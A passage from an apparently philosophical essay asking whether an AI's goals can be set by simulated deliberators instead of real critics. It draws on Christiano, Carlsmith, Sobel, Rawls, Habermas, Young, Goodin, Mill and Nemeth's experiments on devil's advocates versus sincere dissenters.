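Copies of her would not help much. Carlsmith considers a procedure in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thinking about it. This would catch slips of attention. But the copies' errors are correlated, so all twenty might assume that people get over losing a hill, and then none of them would question it.

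One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a safeguard against ideas that take over the minds that consider them. Some copies would explore a dangerous line of thought in a locked room, and a supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test while denying that they had encountered such an idea. The test would catch a copy who knew that something had gone wrong, but not one whom the idea had fully persuaded, because she would sincerely report that she had learned something important.

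Isolation could also change which objections she takes seriously. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart*, a post about a different design, likes Christiano's because it assumes less about the nature of morality. The commenter also suspects that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined, and that their surroundings, especially status games, play a big role. Alone in the enclosure, she has nobody to impress, which might free her from fashionable opinions. But she also won't have to face a critic the next day, which is ordinarily one reason to give him a second hearing.

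### Whether one mind can hold many lives

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati had already asked whether one person could fully understand even her own possible lives. They were criticizing full-information accounts of a person's good, which hold that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, the various ways her life might go (Norlin 1995, reviewing Rosati's paper). On these accounts, her fully informed self is her ideal adviser. Sobel concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach was unworkable.

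Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 set out Sobel's argument in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). It depends on the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by living them and that living one life can bias a person's experience of another. Suppose an adviser has to compare life as a sailor with life as a nun who has never wanted to be anything else. If she lives the sailor's life first, she will remember it in the convent and never find out what it is like to have known only the convent. She could instead forget each life after living it and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then be neither the sailor nor the nun, and remembering a vocation she no longer has may be very different from having one. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane.

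Sobel attributes the problem to idealization itself. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he writes that the limitations idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The nun's devotion, for example, may depend partly on what she has not seen.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that full information about all of one's possible lives is a coherent idea. She further objects, according to Beaulieu's thesis replying to her, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. For example, a timid man may wish he were brave. If his adviser is the same timid man with more information, the adviser may recommend a very safe life, and the man could reasonably ask why he should listen. Sobel's argument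 is mainly about whether the adviser could judge the lives accurately, but Rosati's objection to the adviser's authority would remain even if he could.

Both were writing about the possible lives of one person. Christiano's deliberator has a harder task in that she would also have to understand strangers, including people whose lives she could never have led. But she does not have to rank every life correctly, which makes her task easier. Christiano claimed only that his goal was not obviously terrible, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a procedure for informing an AI can make some mistakes, whereas a theory defining what is good for someone must give a plausible answer in every case.

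Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* makes a related reply to Sobel, whose argument, as gwern reconstructs it, fails without the premise that the adviser must never err. People manage with rough comparisons of ice cream flavours, for example. This reply works well against Sobel's stronger conclusion, but the isolated deliberator's errors would be systematic, and worst for the lives least like her own.

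Another reply is that one can judge a life without living it. Anton Tupa, whose dissertation gwern discusses, thinks that knowing facts about a life can be enough. Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he does not want his extrapolated volition to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would judge the addict's experience from outside, by his present values. This is sensible for heroin, but the deliberator could treat the nun the same way and conclude that her devotion is only an effect of living in a convent. The deliberator needs to tell lives that distort judgment from lives that reveal something, and she can use only her own judgment to do so.

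Beaulieu's simpler answer to Rosati is to count a person's ideals among her motives. The timid man's adviser would then take into account that he wants to be brave. According to gwern's summary, Beaulieu also thinks a good enough memory would let one mind appreciate different viewpoints. On the risk of insanity, gwern complains that Sobel attributes human weaknesses to an ideal agent that need not have them. Christiano's deliberator would have them, at least at first, because she is a model of a human being. She might redesign herself to be sturdier, but she would still have the original weaknesses when she chose the new design.

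Sobel (2009) nonetheless defends idealization against David Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Enoch argued that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery only because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If a person's responses make things valuable, he saw no similar reason to improve those responses. Sobel answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order. So a critic can correct someone who has misunderstood what she is choosing, even if there is no independent truth about value. The villager could do this for the deliberator by telling her what losing the hill would be like. But ice cream is a more favourable case than a decade in a convent, which often changes what a person cares about.

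### Several advisers and one verdict

If one mind cannot hold all these lives, a procedure could divide them among several. Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider a parliament, inspired by Bostrom, of versions of a person extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. The nun and the sailor could each keep their own outlook, so nobody would need amnesia, and they would decide by voting and trading. Christiano's deliberator could try something similar with copies of herself, but each copy's convent or ship would contain only what the procedure knew about convents and ships.

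The parliament also answers another of Sobel's objections, that a person's outlook changes over time and so she has a whole series of ideal advisers who may disagree. But it does so by assuming that there is an acceptable way to combine their verdicts. Carlsmith's Francene shows why voting might not be enough. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she loses money by trading holidays in a circle. Suppose she consults three advisers, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

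- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York
- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco

New York beats San Francisco by two votes to one, San Francisco beats Los Angeles by two to one, and Los Angeles beats New York by two to one, which brings her back to where she started.

Adding up scores would avoid the circularity, but somebody has to put the scores on a common scale. If the nun gives the convent 10 and the sea 0, and the sailor gives the sea 100 and the convent 0, the total favours the sea, perhaps only because the sailor used bigger numbers. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call this an intrapersonal version of the problem of comparing different people's well-being. A reader asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person if nobody accepts one as the final solution between people. The advisers could bargain without a common scale, but the result would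 depend on what happens if bargaining fails, as it did in Cederborg's case.

Somebody also has to choose the members. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection could lead to "a vote by the mad". They concede that, if Sobel is right about experience, no member could compare her own life with all the others. A nun who has never been to sea may vote against a life at sea for the wrong reasons, and the vote would not correct her mistake if most of the other members were nuns with the same inexperience.

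### Advisers and judges

Carlsmith doubts that any refinement of the procedure would identify one privileged result. Full information is the most natural candidate, but different routes to it could lead to different values, the possibility that troubled Goertzel. Even after learning everything, a person would still have to decide between her conflicting desires. She could choose a procedure based on her present attitudes, but those conflict as well, and relying on them would treat her current opinion about procedures as infallible. She could ask which procedure her idealized self would choose, but she would need a procedure to find that self. A procedure can also too easily produce a self who approves of it. Someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could probably make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

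Idealized selves can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks few if any of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagreed about much else. A warning from many different simulated critics can therefore matter even though none of them has special authority. He likewise treats his imagined ghost civilization as a source of candidate advisers whom he is free to follow or ignore. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

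Someone who consults simulated critics as advisers does not have to combine their verdicts. If the nun and the sailor disagree, he can listen to both, learn that the choice is harder than he thought, and ignore any bad advice. Sobel worried that an ideal adviser, used to a far better existence, might conclude that her ordinary counterpart was better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that she would be overreacting to the loss, since people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and would correct for this before asking her opinion. Without the correction, her advice would be unpleasant but could be ignored, whereas her verdict would be binding if she were the judge.

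Christiano's deliberator acts as a judge, because the U she returns defines the AI's goal. If she has wrongly dismissed the villager, he can protest to the AI, but his protest will count only as much as U weights it. She could protect him by giving real people's objections weight in U, which would make her verdict more like advice. But she would have to see the need for this while still confident that she had understood him.

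As advisers improve, their advice becomes harder to check. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This adviser tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake, but cannot explain why. Carlsmith can't check the advice, so he can only decide whether to trust the adviser. Christiano's small steps would help, because each adviser would be only slightly more advanced than the people evaluating him.

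Carlsmith concludes that he gets to choose whom to listen to, which is reasonable when he is choosing his own values. But if an AI acted for everyone, somebody would have to choose advisers for billions of people, many of whom would have picked different ones.

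## Rawls, Habermas and Goodin on whether one reasoner can speak for everyone

The political philosopher John Rawls tried to make it unimportant who does the reasoning. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, a revised edition of the 1971 book), he looks for principles to govern a society's basic institutions by imagining people who choose them together without knowing who they are. He calls this situation the original position and argues that if it is fair, whatever the people in it would agree to is just.

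Rawls calls the people in the original position the parties, and puts them behind a "veil of ignorance". A party does not know her class, talents or generation, what she thinks makes life worth living, or even whether she dislikes taking risks. But she does know economics, psychology and any other general facts that bear on the choice. Rawls withholds the particular facts because people use them to favour themselves. For example, a landowner who does not know that he owns land has no reason to argue for low taxes on it.

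People who know their own circumstances can freely agree to very unequal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the example of John Locke's social contract, whose parties know everything about themselves. Locke assumes that most of them, including all the women and any man without enough property, would agree to give up their equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society, leaving the vote to a small class of propertied men.

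### One person picked at random

Behind the veil, the parties cannot tell how they differ from one another. They are also equally rational and similarly situated, so any argument that convinces one of them convinces them all. Rawls concludes, in a section reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), that we can view their agreement from the standpoint of "one person selected at random". He adds that a referee who carried proposals and reasons between the parties, forbade coalitions and announced when they had agreed would be superfluous, because their deliberations must be similar.

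Rawls writes that anyone can "simulate the deliberations" of the original position at any time by accepting the same restrictions on what they may appeal to, and he insists that it must make no difference who does this or when. He also denies that the original position is an assembly of everyone who will ever live, or could live. His procedure needs no information about any particular mind, whereas CEV starts from the minds of everyone alive.

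The veil also prevents bargaining. Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite's analysis gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong, and Cederborg found the same fault in the bargaining scheme for CEV. Behind the veil, Matthew would not know that he was the trumpeter, so he would not know which division to insist on.

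However, the veil of ignorance that prevents parties from making threats also prevents them from giving testimony. Suppose a woman has spent ten years looking after her bedridden father. Behind the veil she has forgotten this, so general facts have to replace her memories. In Rawls's construction they can, because he stipulates that the parties have access to all general facts. They would know how caring for a relative affects people's earnings, friendships and health.

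A philosopher who simulates Rawls's parties does not know all the general facts. If he has never thought of care as work, he may simulate a party who has never thought of it either. Rawls defines the parties to be alike, so a second party would add nothing to the first, but it does not follow that a second philosopher would add nothing.

The philosopher also decides what the parties can choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they choose from a list of the major conceptions of justice in the tradition of social and political philosophy. A conception from some other tradition gets onto the list only if the philosopher has heard of it. If he adds it because somebody told him about it, a real person has improved the procedure from outside.

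Since the parties do not know their own aims, Rawls has them assume that they want more liberty, more opportunity and more means to pursue whatever their aims turn out to be. He grants that some may discover, for religious or other reasons, that they do not want more of these things, but he says nobody has to accept a larger share. That answer works for a monk, who can give his money away, but less well for a farming sect that wants to live among neighbours who also own little, because refusing its own share does not change what the neighbours own.

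Rawls found one case where the veil of ignorance fails. The parties know they are all alive at the same time and cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so they could agree that nobody has a duty to save for later generations. He therefore adds an assumption that they care about their descendants, and requires them to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls made this sensible repair without hearing from anyone not yet born, but he could make it only because he noticed the problem. He also says he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution", so some judgments about justice have to come before the simulation.

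### Where Rawls wants more than one person

Rawls thinks even ideal legislators need to discuss laws with one another rather than rely on one person's reasoning. They have to apply the principles the parties have chosen, and he expects them to disagree because the social facts are often ambiguous. In everyday life, he says, other people correct our partiality and show us the limits of our vision. Ideal legislators are already impartial, but none of them knows everything the others know or can draw every inference they could draw together. Discussion still helps them by combining their information and widening the range of arguments.

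Rawls warns against a statistical argument for the same conclusion. If three legislators judge a law independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, which is better than any one of them alone. This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each legislator has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority does worse than one legislator, at about 35 per cent. And if the other two follow whoever speaks first, the majority is right only as often as the first speaker. Rawls points out that legislators who talk to one another do influence one another, so the calculation does not apply to them.

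He would also give no extra weight to legislators who feel more confident or would be more upset to lose, whereas Yudkowsky let strong wishes count for more than weak ones. The carer's desperation would therefore get her no extra votes, though the legislators might learn something about her situation from it.

Rawls leaves some decisions to actual discussion. His principles rule out extreme rates of saving, for example, but do not set an exact rate, so he accepts whatever a conscientious majority chooses within the permitted range. He also gives real critics a way to object after the vote. In his theory of civil disobedience, a minority openly and nonviolently breaks the law to tell the majority that it has violated principles they share. The protesters need not stop if the courts eventually rule against them. This protects real critics who persist, as simulated critics do not, but only if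 they can appeal to the community's existing sense of justice. Someone who thinks that this sense of justice is itself mistaken is, in Rawls's terms, a militant. Rawls thinks militant action is sometimes justified but does not offer a theory of it.

### Habermas's demand for actual discourse

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks even the basic principles need a real discussion. Habermas (1998) argues that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it "as participants in a practical discourse", meaning a discussion in which people exchange reasons about what to do. He complained that Rawls, like Immanuel Kant, had made reasoning about justice monological, so that each person could apply the test of impartiality alone.

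Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, considers this complaint partly accurate and partly exaggerated. Saward (2002) even calls the original position a famous model of ideal dialogue. Both descriptions are partly true, since Rawls sets up a conversation and then shows that all the speakers would say the same thing.

Habermas's principle might also allow simulation. It concerns what people *could* agree to, and someone very good at predicting people might work that out without having them discuss it. To rule this out, Habermas needs a reason why the discussion has to take place.

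One possible reason is that the predictor will make mistakes. He may assume that the woman looking after her father wants money, when she mostly wants one night a week off, and she could correct him in a minute. The discussion might also change what she wants. If she met other carers, she might stop seeing her exhaustion as bad luck and start seeing it as something the law could relieve. To predict that, he would have to simulate the other carers too.

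Another reason is that the reasoner may wrong her even if he makes no mistakes, like the judge who predicts a defendant's testimony instead of hearing it. The norm will bind her, and working out that she would accept it is not the same as asking for her agreement. Habermas describes his subject as a morality of equal respect for everybody, which suggests that he cares about this wrong as well as about error.

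Rawls's defenders can reply that real discussions are full of the pressures the veil removes. Locke's women and poor men, for example, agreed to lose their vote. Habermas must therefore distinguish agreement people reach through argument from agreement they reach because they are frightened, tired or dependent on someone else in the discussion. To do so, he too has to imagine a meeting better than any actual one. But people can at least compare a real meeting with the ideal. A participant can complain that the chairman cut her off, and others who were there can say whether he did.

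Rawls replied to Habermas in 1995 that real citizens judge the original position itself. Nobody has to accept a principle merely because imaginary parties chose it. Readers can decide that the veil of ignorance hides too much, or that the resulting principles conflict with convictions they won't give up. In a later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he also says that officials and candidates should explain to other citizens their reasons for the fundamental political positions they support.

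This reply treats the imaginary parties as advisers. Real people stay outside the simulation and can ignore it, as Carlsmith ignores idealized selves he dislikes. The reply is a good answer for a work of philosophy, since readers are free to reject the argument. It would be much less reassuring if somebody put the conclusion into effect without asking them.

It is also hard to reconcile with another part of the theory. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements do not bind anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls does not need them to, because the original position only helps people discover what their own convictions commit them to. If its premises correctly represent those convictions, people are committed to the resulting principles whether or not they accept them, and a citizen who rejects the principles has failed to live up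 to her own views.

But somebody has to establish that the premises represent her convictions. Suppose the carer says they do not, because the parties will not sacrifice their interests for one another and she thinks justice begins with people who depend on us. Rawls might answer that he assumed this indifference only so that his conclusions would not depend on people being kind. He may be right that this is the safer assumption, but her protest is evidence about her convictions, and probably better evidence than he could get by consulting his own. He needs to hear from people like her to find out whether the premises represent their convictions.

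### Benhabib and Young on other people's perspectives

In a 1987 essay, Seyla Benhabib, a philosopher influenced by Habermas, distinguished the generalized other from the concrete other. We see someone as a generalized other when we regard her as a rational being with the same rights and duties as ourselves, and as a concrete other when we regard her as a particular person with her own history, attachments and needs. Rawls's veil of ignorance removes everything that makes the parties concrete. Benhabib argues that without concrete others there is no real plurality of perspectives behind the veil.

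Rawls could hardly object to the description, since he dismissed the referee for the same reason. He wanted the parties to be alike so that none could favour herself. Benhabib thinks this defeats the purpose, because we can take another person's point of view only if it differs from our own.

Her argument is mainly about error. Before anyone can apply a rule that treats like cases alike, they have to decide which cases are alike. A philosopher may class an evening with a bedridden father as leisure because nobody pays for it, while the carer would class it as work, like a night shift. If every party in his simulation describes the evening as he does, impartial reasoning won't reveal the carer's description. Christiano's deliberator has the same problem when she consults copies of herself. People may also resent being treated as interchangeable, but the argument doesn't depend on this moral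 complaint.

Rawls has a partial answer. Behind the veil of ignorance, a party might turn out to be anyone, including the carer, so she has a selfish reason to take the carer's position seriously. This has a considerable advantage over asking a comfortable person to be compassionate. But although she has a motive to protect herself against misfortunes, the veil doesn't help her learn which misfortunes there are.

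The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that imagining each concrete person in turn won't work either, because we cannot reverse positions with other people and must ask them instead. Someone who imagines himself in another person's place brings his own history with him. A sighted man who closes his eyes to learn what blindness is like may walk into a table, but he has imagined only the first five minutes of losing his sight. He hasn't imagined the life of a woman blind from birth, who never went through that loss and walks to work every morning by a route she knows well.

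Young's claim is too strong if it means that imagination always fails. The sighted man can correctly guess that the woman would like pedestrian crossings to make a sound. He might also guess, wrongly, that she would give almost anything to see. Both guesses may seem equally obvious to him, so he has no good way to tell which to trust. That is enough to support Young's advice in most ordinary cases, since asking her is usually easy.

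This part of the argument is also about error, but Young's advice has a moral side too. If he plans the woman's life from his own guesses, he treats himself as the authority on it. Asking her would acknowledge that she knows more about it and is entitled to a say.

Asking people does not guarantee that anyone will take their answers seriously. Scudder (2015) reports that Young and Lynn Sanders both criticise forums that permit only rational argument. They argue that these rules favour people who already have power, including white men, and exclude groups who communicate in other ways, such as emotional speech or rhetoric. For example, the carer might describe the night her father fell, and the chairman might dismiss her account because she did not present it as an argument.

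A solitary reasoner can easily make the chairman's mistake without noticing. He is likely to imagine the carer's objection as a short argument with a premise he can dispute, because he knows how to answer arguments. He may never imagine the story, or the anger that would have made him realize how badly he had misjudged her situation. If Young and Sanders are right about forums, a bad forum and a solitary reasoner could lose the same objections, though people outside the forum can at least see who left early.

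### Goodin's deliberation within

The political theorist Robert Goodin defends imagined discussion, which he called "democratic deliberation within" in 2000 and developed at book length in *Reflective Democracy*. Goodin (2003) thinks counting votes can be a good way to find the truth in purely factual disputes. But political disputes mix facts with values, so people also need to listen to one another, and they cannot do that in a country of millions. If a million citizens each spoke for one minute, without breaks, the meeting would last 694 days.

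Goodin suggests that people hold much of the discussion in their own heads, since much of any ordinary conversation happens in the listener's head anyway. Suppose a woman at a meeting about cuts to a bus service says only, "You've never had to catch the last one." Her listener fills in the shift that ends at eleven, the dark stop and the long walk home if she misses it. Since he can fill in so much from one sentence, he may be able to do something similar when she is not there.

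According to the publisher's summary, Goodin wants people to imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about. This makes the proposal more plausible and less solitary than it first sounds, because the imagining starts from what real people have said or written. The more widely someone reads, the more kinds of critics he can imagine. If he reads only one newspaper, he will mostly imagine the people its reporters have interviewed, and if those reporters never take the bus, he may not imagine the woman at all.

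In a conversation, the woman can also interrupt. She might say that she meant the last bus from the hospital and was thinking of visitors, not night workers. The listener did most of the thinking, but he was working on the wrong problem until she corrected him with one sentence. So the amount of thinking he does alone doesn't show that he could manage without her.

Goodin's proposal is strongest when the people affected cannot take part in the discussion. His publisher describes its reach as expansive across time and distance, and future generations are the clearest example. People born in 2150 cannot join an actual discussion, as Habermas would want, or answer questions, as Young would want, so if only those who speak for themselves count, future generations do not count at all. A citizen who imagines his great-granddaughter living beside a store of nuclear waste may do it badly, but he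 has no better critic to consult on her behalf.

Nobody can correct a reasoner's picture of a future person. A developer may say that our grandchildren will need jobs, while a conservationist says they will need the forest, and each can sincerely imagine a grandchild who agrees with him. If they were arguing about what people in the next town need, they could ask those people.

Once people are used to imagining those who cannot attend a deliberation, they may be tempted to imagine those who can, because this is easier than inviting them and avoids confrontation. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation* (2015), a draft paper, recommends something close to this for randomly selected citizens, suggesting "to put it bluntly, that talking is bad and imagining is good". It reports tentative experiments comparing ways to help people imagine a deliberation. Such comparisons can identify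 a good way to prompt the imagination, but they cannot show that imagining works better than talking. They would not have persuaded John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believed them.

### The Bloomfield Track jury

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who learn about a public issue and then discuss what to do about it. The issue was the Bloomfield Track, a road through the rainforest in Queensland. Goodin and Niemeyer compared how much the jurors' attitudes changed during the information phase with how much they changed during the formal discussion phase.

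The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase. Goodin and Niemeyer think this phase involved a great deal of "deliberation within", and that internal reflection may be far more important than advocates of deliberative democracy have supposed. In a chapter also titled *When does deliberation begin?*, they suggest it might be possible to prompt such reflection even in mass politics.

The result does count against the view that minds change only once the formal debate starts. The blog post *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation (2016)* goes further and concludes from the study that jurors need only exposure to balanced arguments and evidence. That doesn't follow, partly because an information phase is not the same as solitary thought.

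Jurors normally learn about an issue from live witnesses, whom they can question, and a jury considering a road may also visit the site. Suppose a juror assumes that local people want the road, and a resident testifies that lorries now pass her house at night. The juror may silently change her mind. That is internal reflection, but a real critic prompted it in person. If the juror asks whether a speed limit would help and the resident says no, they have had a short discussion before the discussion phase begins. Large deliberative events, such as South Korea's poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, also combine expert presentations with group discussion, so reflection and discussion can be just as hard to separate there.

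The order of the phases matters too, because people usually have more to learn at the beginning, which gives the first phase an advantage. If a juror starts ten points away from the view she would hold after considering everything, and each phase takes her half the remaining distance, the first phase moves her five points and the second two and a half. The first then appears twice as important, even though the two are equally powerful. If the jurors had talked before receiving the information, the discussion would have had that advantage.

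They also knew that a discussion was coming. Someone who expects to defend her opinion in front of other people has a reason to look for its weak points beforehand. Part of what Goodin and Niemeyer call deliberation within may therefore depend on expecting a discussion, and could shrink if the organisers cancelled the discussion and sent everyone home to think.

How much people change their views also doesn't measure how well they reasoned. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* itself mentions research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their views more than people who only received it. If more change meant more deliberation, this result would favour discussion. The post instead treats it as a possible warning, because people who talk to one another lose their independence and can magnify one another's mistakes. That may be right, but then the larger change in the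 Bloomfield information phase could also be for the worse. A discussion that changed nobody's mind could still be valuable if it showed the jurors that their reasons survived criticism.

The argument from independence has another weakness. Jurors who never speak to one another can still share an error if they all read the same briefing. Keeping them apart stops one juror from misleading the rest, but it also stops a juror who has driven the road from telling the others that the briefing's traffic figure is absurd.

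A fairer test would randomly assign people to read a briefing alone, to read it and then discuss it, or to question live witnesses without discussing the issue among themselves. In each group, only some people would expect to defend their views afterwards. Researchers would also need to measure whether people's views had improved, for example by how many relevant objections they could state and how accurately they could describe what residents wanted.

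Even if the people who read alone did best, somebody would have had to write their briefing. The writer would decide which objections to include and how strongly to put them, so the readers would be answering the writer's version of the critics. The writer could ask the road's supporters and opponents whether the briefing was fair to them, and each side would probably find something missing.

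## The devil's advocate compared with the sincere dissenter

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people should not learn the objections to a disputed opinion only from teachers who hold that opinion, because the teachers will put the objections in their own words and add their own refutations. People should hear the objections "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them. Mill seems to retract part of this in the next paragraph, where he writes that if an important truth has no opponents, it is indispensable to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

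Both claims follow from Mill's view of what understanding an opinion requires. In geometry all the argument is on one side, so a student who follows the proof understands the theorem even if nobody has ever denied it. On other subjects people have to weigh conflicting reasons. An astronomer may have good evidence that the earth goes round the sun, but he doesn't understand the grounds of his opinion until he can show why the rival theory is wrong. In morals and politics, Mill thinks, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour a different one, so a person who cannot answer the other side is missing most of the argument for his own.

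Someone testing an opinion needs the opposing case at full strength. People who believe that case are usually the best source, since they have worked hardest on it, but if there are none, he has to construct it himself. Mill says that opinions on subjects open to dispute count as knowledge only if their holder has been through the mental process that an active controversy would require, though he may go through it "of himself". Mill admired Socrates's questioning as a way of prompting this process, and regretted that modern education had nothing to replace it.

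A defender of simulated critics can use this second claim, because it makes the mental process essential and leaves open who supplies the objections. But Mill recommends imagined opponents for truths that nobody contests any more, and an idealization procedure would start in a world full of real dissenters. When there are real dissenters, he tells us to thank them for doing what we would otherwise have to do "with much greater labour". If that labour were the only drawback of imagining opponents, a powerful enough computer might remove it.

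Mill has two other reasons for wanting real opponents, and extra labour would not address either. First, real objectors can check the answers they get, as Christian Rovner did when he kept questioning Yudkowsky. Second, opposing doctrines often share the truth between them. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth than the admirers of civilisation he attacked, but right about the worth of a simple life and the hypocrisies of artificial society. An admirer of civilisation who imagined an opponent might have made him much easier to answer.

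Intelligent people of good character still need opponents. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he credits with an open intellect, the tenderest heart and moral writings very close to the teachings of Christ. Marcus persecuted Christians anyway, because he believed their religion would dissolve society. In some respects he was already the improved person that an idealization procedure is meant to produce. He had real Christians to listen to, so the existence of real critics was not enough to correct him.

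Mill also worried that, without frequent argument, people come to hold even a true opinion as a "dead dogma" and may forget what the words mean. If a simulated society argues out a moral question and an AI acts on the conclusion, living people would receive that conclusion much as believers inherit a creed, because only the simulated people have had the argument. A more accurate simulation would not help with this unless living people could follow the debate.

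### An official critic of saints

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church, formally called the Promoter of the Faith. Pope Sixtus V established the office in 1587, although the Church had used such an officer earlier in the century. The Promoter was a canon lawyer appointed to argue against each proposed saint. He questioned the candidate's character, looked for weaknesses in the evidence and might argue that the miracles were fraudulent. God's advocate argued for the candidate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth notes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that canonization could take decades or even centuries.

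The Promoter did not have to believe the candidate was a fraud. His office gave him a standing duty to examine the evidence, which made him better prepared than someone told at the start of a meeting that it is her turn to disagree. But he worked for the institution whose decision he was testing, and his job was to question the candidate, not the Church's idea of a saint.

Pope John Paul II reduced the role's power in 1983. Nemeth writes that the Church eliminated the traditional position, but the Vatican still has a Promoter of the Faith. A Promoter of Justice now checks the accuracy of the inquiry into a candidate's life. Beatifications, the step before sainthood, increased after the reforms. This increase is poor evidence of what the old advocate had been preventing, because the reforms also cut the waiting period from 50 years to five and the number of miracles required at each stage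 from two to one.

The Church can still listen to outsiders. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. According to Nemeth, one of Hitchens's complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism, which a lawyer working for the Church would be unlikely to count against a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth guesses that his criticism still led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

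### The same words from an assigned critic

Nemeth wanted to know whether an assigned critic could have the same effect as a sincere one who used the same words. Her later article describes the experiment in the first of two papers she and her colleagues published in 2001. People sat in groups of four, with partitions between them, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight ranges of compensation for pain and suffering, from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Everyone began below $150,000.

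Each participant read arguments that appeared to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with her. The third also agreed in one condition, but in the others she argued for high compensation, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the material, and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position.

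Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate had the opposite effect from the one its supporters hope for, and that people seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along. She compares them with people who faced sincere dissent, so this comparison alone does not show that the advocate made anyone more one-sided than they would have been without a critic. People can also list balanced thoughts and still decide badly, and there is no known correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering against which to check their decisions.

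The second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, reported, tested whether a devil's advocate works better if she believes what she is saying. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was the experimenters' accomplice and typed the same scripted comments every time. Some groups took her for a sincere dissenter. Other groups knew that she was playing devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what they knew about her real opinion:

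- they did not know it;
- they knew that she agreed with the majority;
- they knew that she believed what she was arguing.

Afterwards the participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions.

Surprisingly, being asked to argue the position removed the benefit of dissent even when the advocate believed her own argument, her colleagues knew that she did, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter. Nemeth's suggested reasons are that a role-player does not show the courage of a real dissenter, that her listeners can't tell how her words relate to her beliefs, and that nobody can persuade her to give up a position she was assigned.

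Uncertainty about her beliefs cannot explain this case, because the others knew them. Her objections might have had less effect because they took no courage, since the experimenter had told her to object and she risked nothing by doing so. Another possible explanation is that she could not be persuaded to stop, because her instructions required her to keep arguing even if the others changed her mind. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of advocate, but this does not show that their effects were exactly equal.

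Nemeth uses both experiments to argue against artificial dissent, but the sincere dissenter in them was artificial too. In the first, she did not exist, and the researchers wrote her lines much as Yudkowsky wrote those of his terrorists. Participants thought harder because they believed that somebody disagreed with them. The experiments therefore show that a scripted critic can make people think harder if they mistake it for a sincere person.

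These experiments cannot show whether sincere dissenters think of better objections than devil's advocates do, because the researchers gave both the same script. That was the right way to isolate the effect of apparent sincerity. But in most real disputes a sincere opponent writes her own arguments, which is partly why Mill wanted to hear from her.

### Groups that really disagreed

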